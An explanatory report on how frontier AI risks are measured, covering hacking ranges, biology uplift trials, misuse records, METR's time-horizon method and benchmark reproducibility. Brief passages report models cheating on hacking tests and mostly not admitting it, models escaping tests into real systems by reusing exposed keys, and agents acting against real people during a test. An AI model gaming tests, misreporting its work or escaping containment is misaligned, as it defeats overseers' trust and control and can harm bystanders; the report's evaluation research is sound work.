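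The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its findings seem to conflict with AISI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems, but reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two results are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets had protections that Zero Energy lacked. OpenAI also uses the word "hardened" to define its Critical level, which a model can reach by developing working attacks on many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is Critical, because they have different ideas of what protections a "hardened" system has.

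Irregular also scored skills separately. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, or avoiding detection, they scored 52% and 51% respectively, so the newer model seems to have brought little improvement there. Evasion matters little in AISI's ranges because no human defenders are present.

Cheating makes these scores harder to interpret. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, July 2026). Most did not admit it when asked. A model that breaks a test's rules to get an answer hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure, though it may have shown another skill that an attacker would value.

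So far AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and it expects to test other companies' models later. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Until AISI tests more models, readers won't know whether Claude or Gemini would do as well on the same network.

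### Biology: strong answers and weak laboratory results

The table converts AISI's 2025 biology results from relative figures into approximate scores, because readers can mistake "90% better than experts" for a score of 90%.

| Skill | Experts' score | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | About 61% (up to 60% above the experts) |
| Advice on what went wrong in a biology experiment | 44% | About 83% (almost 90% above the experts) |
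| The same kind of advice, based on photographs | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Above the experts for the first time |

Models could also write detailed laboratory instructions that experts later showed were workable. They were worse at designing plasmids, rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the pieces in online databases but struggled to combine them into a complete design.

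AISI also tested how much models help people by asking non-experts to write a protocol for a virology procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the practical effect depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of that group wrote a feasible protocol, about 34% of the AI group would have done so. If only 1% did, the AI group's success rate would be less than 5%.

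*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices tried a series of laboratory tasks that together represent part of the work of making a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, or about four people against five. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices complete the sequence.

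The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even this could have been chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't distinguish between no effect and a doubling.

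These results are less contradictory than they look. A question set measures what the model knows when an expert has written a clear question. A novice using the model in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. Some of the work also requires manual skill, which written advice can't supply.

AISI's question sets compare the model with experts, whereas the trial compares novices who have AI with novices who have a search engine. A model can beat experts on difficult questions and still add little to a web search on the simpler questions that beginners ask.

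*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that models could raise people with little training to expert level, but it tested only work done on a computer. Taken with the earlier evidence, this suggests that AI has made planning much easier and practical work only a little easier, if at all. If so, laboratory skill would still be the main obstacle for a complete novice. A trained technician who lacks specialist knowledge could gain much more, because AI is strongest at supplying that knowledge. A trial of novices can't show how large that gain would be.

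AISI has some laboratory evidence that points the other way. It reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Readers can't tell how much the model helped without the success rate of a group that had no AI. The people who used it most may also have been the most determined. AISI gave no figures for these studies but said it aimed to publish more of the results.

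Such figures would be valuable because laboratory trials take so long that the models tested are old by the time the results are published. AISI's two biology posts of October 2026 don't fill this gap. One examines whether coding agents can rebuild specialist biology software from a published paper. The other reports that removing dangerous data from protein models' training sets was effective but might not survive retraining. Readers in late 2026 therefore have recent scores for what models know, but only mid-2025 data on how much they help in a laboratory. They may overestimate the danger if they treat the recent scores as a measure of both, or underestimate it if they assume the 2025 trial's results still hold.

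An attacker would also have to obtain materials, produce enough of the agent and use it. Nobody can safely run a full test of the last two steps, so judgments about them will continue to depend on experts and past cases.

### What records of misuse add

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. Records of actual misuse are one way to check the tests. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition of the report discussed AI-assisted hacking largely as a hypothetical risk, whereas the 2026 edition covers real incidents, including partly automated attacks by state-level groups.

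Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported regularly on such attacks since the summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September 22, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but there was no visible sign of a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts had still seen no such rise in the exploitation of flaws, but the NCSC's chief executive warned that one might be coming (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

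Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that AI gave the attackers speed, persistence and low cost, but no ability that a typical attacker would lack, and that they were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly forecasts that AI will help hostile groups work faster and on a larger scale but probably won't change their goals.

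The most publicised test results of 2026 were about unknown flaws and sophisticated exploits, but the attacks that the NCSC describes rely on old weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs, which AI can now find in minutes. This difference is consistent with accurate tests, since attackers have little reason to use a new flaw while old ones still work, and many of them use cheap open models rather than the models that scored highest. AISI estimated in July that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Tests of today's closed models may therefore predict next year's attacks better than this year's.

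The records also agree with the tests about evasion. The NCSC finds that these AI tools are noisy and easy to detect, which fits Irregular's finding that evasion had hardly improved. This agreement carries some weight because the two kinds of evidence come from different models and settings, but the NCSC warns that later tools could be quieter.

Accidents during testing have provided more evidence. Over the summer, developers' models got out of their tests and into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. AI agents also acted against real people during one of AISI's hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and was able to resume most of its work around October 1. It has since tightened the agents' internet access, which it had allowed because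 a real attacker would have it. The change makes the tests safer, but it may make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

Records of misuse have large gaps too. Companies don't detect every attack or report every one they detect, and they often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. A lack of incidents is also hard to interpret. Few people could use Mythos Preview in its first weeks, so the lack of incidents during that time may be due to Anthropic's restrictions rather than the model being harmless.

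For biology, the absence of attacks is even weaker evidence. If a serious biological attack would normally happen once in 50 years and AI tripled that rate, the chance of a year without one would fall only from 98% to 94%, so a year without an attack would be almost as likely as before. Ordinary cyberattacks are so frequent that a tripling would probably show up within weeks. Real-world data can therefore correct a mistaken view of hacking fairly soon, but people who disagree about biological risk have to rely on tests, and testers have the most reason to withhold those results.

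### How gaps keep people apart

The dispute over Mythos Preview shows how sensible people can keep disagreeing when they see different evidence. Suppose an Anthropic engineer and an outside researcher both start out giving a 50% chance that the model is a real leap. The engineer examines dozens of unpublished flaws, judges them 20 times more likely to turn up if the leap is real than if it isn't, and so raises the estimate to 95%. The researcher sees mainly the announcement. If a company would make such an announcement 90% of the time when the leap was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the researcher's estimate should rise only to 60%.

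The engineer and the researcher may each think the other is mistaken, though neither is. The researcher seems to the engineer to be ignoring the danger, and the researcher suspects the engineer of repeating the company's marketing. More argument won't help much, because the engineer can't describe the flaws until someone has fixed them. Results from a tester who doesn't sell the model can bring their views closer sooner, as AISI's did in April. American readers have had fewer such results since the government halted CAISI's public reports.

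When results for a step are missing, people can also assume whatever fits their existing beliefs. Someone worried about AI may assume that a model that beats experts at virology questions could guide a novice through the laboratory work. Someone less worried may treat the trial of novices as proof that it couldn't, although the trial covered only beginners and models from mid-2025. They seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is because each has good evidence about a different step and is guessing about the other.

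## How do published results lead to better tests?

When testers publish their methods and data, others can find their mistakes, reuse their tools and build harder tests. The best-documented case is the time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI model can complete, which METR introduced in March 2025. METR has released its code and its results for each task, and statisticians, bloggers and METR's own staff have used them to find errors and propose better estimates.

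### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. One scale can then cover tasks from recognising a file's type from its name (3 seconds) to speeding up a tool for testing financial trades (8 hours).

METR first pays professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For times of one hour and four hours, that gives two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits this curve to the agent's results:

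chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, and *h* and β are chosen to best fit the curve to the agent's results. On a logarithmic time scale, where going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight, this is an S-shaped logistic curve. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would have an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour task.

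METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months.

A time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always solved a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

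Other testers can apply the method to any tasks for which they have human completion times and pass-or-fail results. UK AISI used it to calculate its doubling times for hacking tasks. Testers usually cap the computing effort an agent may use, and UK AISI found that raising the cap changes both the agent's measured ability and the apparent pace of progress. Two testers' doubling times are therefore comparable only if their agents had similar caps.

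The method works less well in some other fields. When METR tried it on video understanding, how long a task took people was a poor guide to whether models could do it. Timing people also takes a lot of work, 2,529 hours in METR's original study. *BRIDGE* (2026) explores predicting human times from models' results, so that testers would not need a new human study for every test.

### What critics found in the data

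Much of the criticism concerns METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. In the original study, people failed almost half of their attempts at tasks longer than a minute, and METR left those failures out when it calculated task lengths. This can understate the lengths, because when someone gives up after six hours, the task can take longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) reported that including the failures raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

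METR had found a bias in the opposite direction. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that estimates of how long tasks take humans are so noisy that a single person's time is often off by a factor of two or three in either direction. The tasks that look longest therefore probably include many whose length METR overestimated. A rough correction lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

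These errors matter much less for the trend than for any single horizon. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every seven months, that equals only about eight months of progress. An error of that size is probably tolerable for a forecaster, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know what a model can do today. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that might change the trend itself. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data to check.

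Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the time humans need to complete them increases. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold jumps.

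They checked their curve by fitting it to four-fifths of the groups of related tasks and predicting the results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every group. The curve beat the best of METR's curves on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than the estimates for recent models.

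Outsiders have also used the same data to measure different things. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. Both figures can be right, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer, so a model can be more reliable than they are without reaching the 50% success rate that METR's measure requires.

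METR and its critics have built on each other's work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considered whether an agent's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, for instance from 50% on a one-hour task to 25% on a two-hour task. Another outsider, Gus Hamilton, fitted a more flexible version of this curve to METR's data, and METR then included it in its own comparison. Hamilton's curve predicted unseen tasks about as well as METR's usual curve, but a version in which all models share the same β did best. Nguyen and Fithian then improved on that version.

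### How METR has revised the measure

METR's first large revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. It also removed some flawed tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, put recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024.

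In March METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure. The software had penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat, and removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also found that better results could lower a model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had failed a few tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and for a strong model a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

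By then METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough for the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the original tasks had taken people 8 hours or less, so METR needed longer ones. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

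*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest revision, published on November 20. The revision adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

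The new tasks address a weakness in the original ones, which a program could all mark automatically. Training works best on that kind of task. The new tasks also make the measure harder to check. Outsiders can rerun a marking program, but they would need their own experts to repeat a judgment about whether an evaluation is useful. METR also estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that human time may stop tracking how hard a task is for AI beyond the 30 hours that the earlier tasks covered. Outsiders can test for this only if METR publishes the results for each new task, as it did for the old ones.

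### What item-level results reveal

METR takes the difficulty of a task from human times. The Rasch model, a standard tool in the statistics of exams, instead estimates it from which test-takers succeed:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is one point higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%.

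Suppose two invented AI models each solve six of ten tasks, and earlier tests have already established how difficult the tasks are:

| Tasks | Difficulty | Chance at ability 0.6 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −2 | 93% | Solves both | Fails both |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | 83% | Solves both | Solves both |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | 65% | Solves both | Solves both |
| 7 and 8 | 1 | 40% | Fails both | Fails both |
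| 9 and 10 | 2 | 20% | Fails both | Solves both |

The Rasch model gives both A and B an ability of about 0.6, the level at which the chances of solving each of the ten tasks add up to six. But at that ability, A's pattern of results is about 3,000 times as likely as B's. B may have seen the answers to tasks 9 and 10, have an unusual mix of skills, or have run into a technical fault on tasks 1 and 2. The tester knows to read B's transcripts for those four tasks first, but would have had no reason to do so after seeing only two scores of 60%.

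The same reasoning can expose faulty questions. If weak models tend to get a question right and strong ones get it wrong, the answer key may be mistaken. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes an extreme case in a study of OpenML-CC18, a standard collection of datasets for comparing programs that sort things into categories. The datasets that seemed hardest were broken, and a program built to get every answer wrong ranked above a perfect one. Only a sixth of the collection was really difficult, and half was redundant.

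Another study in the digest used these methods to forecast scores reliably after discarding 99.9% of the questions. This could save a lot of money on general benchmarks. Discarding questions is riskier in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a single task that a model unexpectedly solves may matter more than its average score.

Item-level data also show how much testers learn from repeating a task. Nguyen and Fithian grouped METR's repeated attempts by model and task, and found that 83% of the groups were all passes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, about 60% would be. Real models are therefore closer to the invented "steady" model, which solves the same tasks every time, than a calculation assuming independence would suggest, and extra attempts add less evidence.

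METR used its results on individual tasks to investigate a suspicious score. About 15% of its tasks are public, and excluding them lowered the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. One possible explanation was that the model had been trained on the public tasks. METR traced almost all of the difference to a few machine-learning tasks that the model solved far more often than its predecessor had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and the model also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR concluded that the drop probably showed how much a handful of tasks can change a time horizon.

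Researchers at Stanford have put question-by-question results from many tests into a public database. They built a contest around it, Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September 1 to November 30, 2026. Entrants wrote programs to predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly, without running the system. The programs received the text of the question and a description of the system, including its release date and the software that drives it. The organisers tested the programs on questions outside the public data and checked the predictions against answers they had never released.

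They score the programs with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the prediction and the result, so lower is better. A program that predicts an 80% chance that a system is right scores 0.04 if the system is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The ten best teams have to publish their code.

If such programs work well, testers could skip questions with predictable results and spend their budgets on the others. They could also investigate a model that does much better or worse than predicted. Predictions for tests on weapons or hacking would probably be less reliable, because developers seldom release the results for individual questions that could be used to train the programs.

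### Recording how each test was run

Testers can't build on each other's scores unless they know how each test was run. On September 22, UK AISI and the EvalEval Coalition, which runs the Evaluation Cards website, described their joint work on this problem in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026).

AISI's main contribution to reproducible testing is Inspect, an open toolkit for running evaluations. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes the maintenance of a companion collection of more than 70 ready-made tests. With this collection, two teams can run the same code instead of each writing their own. EvalEval has a shared database for the results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that one program converts results from Inspect and two other popular tools into a single format, and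 another checks each submission. Contributors can include the model's answer to every prompt. They can also leave fields blank, which brings in more results but leaves many records incomplete.

Evaluation scores can depend heavily on the setup. IBM Research reports differences of up to 20 percentage points between supposedly identical evaluations. One cause is the wording and layout of the prompts, which often varied from paper to paper, as *olmo eval* from the research institute Ai2 notes. In 2024, Ai2 published a standard that specified such choices.

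EvalEval now lists 134,652 results, up from about 102,000 in June. It compared scores across different setups in 2,761 groups of results, and the scores diverged in 475 groups, or 17%. At least one detail of the setup is missing for 78% of all results, down from 96.5% in June, though the drop may partly reflect changes in what the site collects and counts.

A complete record lets someone else rerun the test and find out why the results differ, though it doesn't make the score correct. In a dangerous-capability test, a 20-point difference caused by the setup could determine whether a model appears to cross a threshold.

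### Errors that only transcripts reveal

Statistics can reveal a strange result but often not its cause. Kirgis and colleagues nearly doubled the average score on τ-Bench Airline by removing 25 faulty tasks, on which the models must have averaged only about 1.6%. Someone with only the item-level results would have taken these for very hard tasks that future models might solve. The researchers had to read the transcripts to learn that the tasks were faulty.

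Cheating causes the opposite error, because the marking program records a pass that the model didn't earn. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. This checking is one reason an evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks, even though the runs themselves should take about a day.

Transcripts can also help testers decide what to test next. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, but o1 did so in only 2. o1 gave up too early in half of its runs. The comparison is rough because the models failed different tasks, and o1's were harder. Still, it suggested that newer agents had become better at recovering from mistakes, and that testers should check whether a failed agent had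 reached its limit or just stopped trying.

### What secret tests can teach

Open tests quickly become less useful, partly because their questions leak into training data. Some organizations therefore keep their test data secret and publish only the scores. In July 2026 NIST announced such a platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

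Scores on a secret test can warn other testers about an open one. If a model does well on the open test but poorly on a secret test of the same skill, the open test may have leaked into its training data. The secret test may also just be harder, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing some of its questions. They also can't find a wrong answer key, discover that a model cheated, or reuse a good task. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) makes the general point that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on.

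Keeping a test private also doesn't stop it from becoming too easy as models improve. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, but its suite still became too easy for the best models within about a year. NIST will face the same problem unless it keeps adding harder questions.

Nguyen and Fithian could test and improve METR's curve without reading the private tasks, because METR had published the human time for each task and every model's results on it. NIST could make a similar compromise by numbering its secret questions and publishing how each model did on each one. Outsiders could then look for redundant questions and for ones that strong models fail and weak models pass, though only NIST could read a suspicious question and check its answer.

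*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that developers hand their internal tests to outside groups, which would run them on many companies' models and share the results while keeping the questions private. A test that one developer now uses only on its own models would then show how its rivals' models compare. Once a private test has become too easy, its owner loses little by publishing the questions, unless the questions themselves are dangerous. Other testers can then learn from how the test was built.
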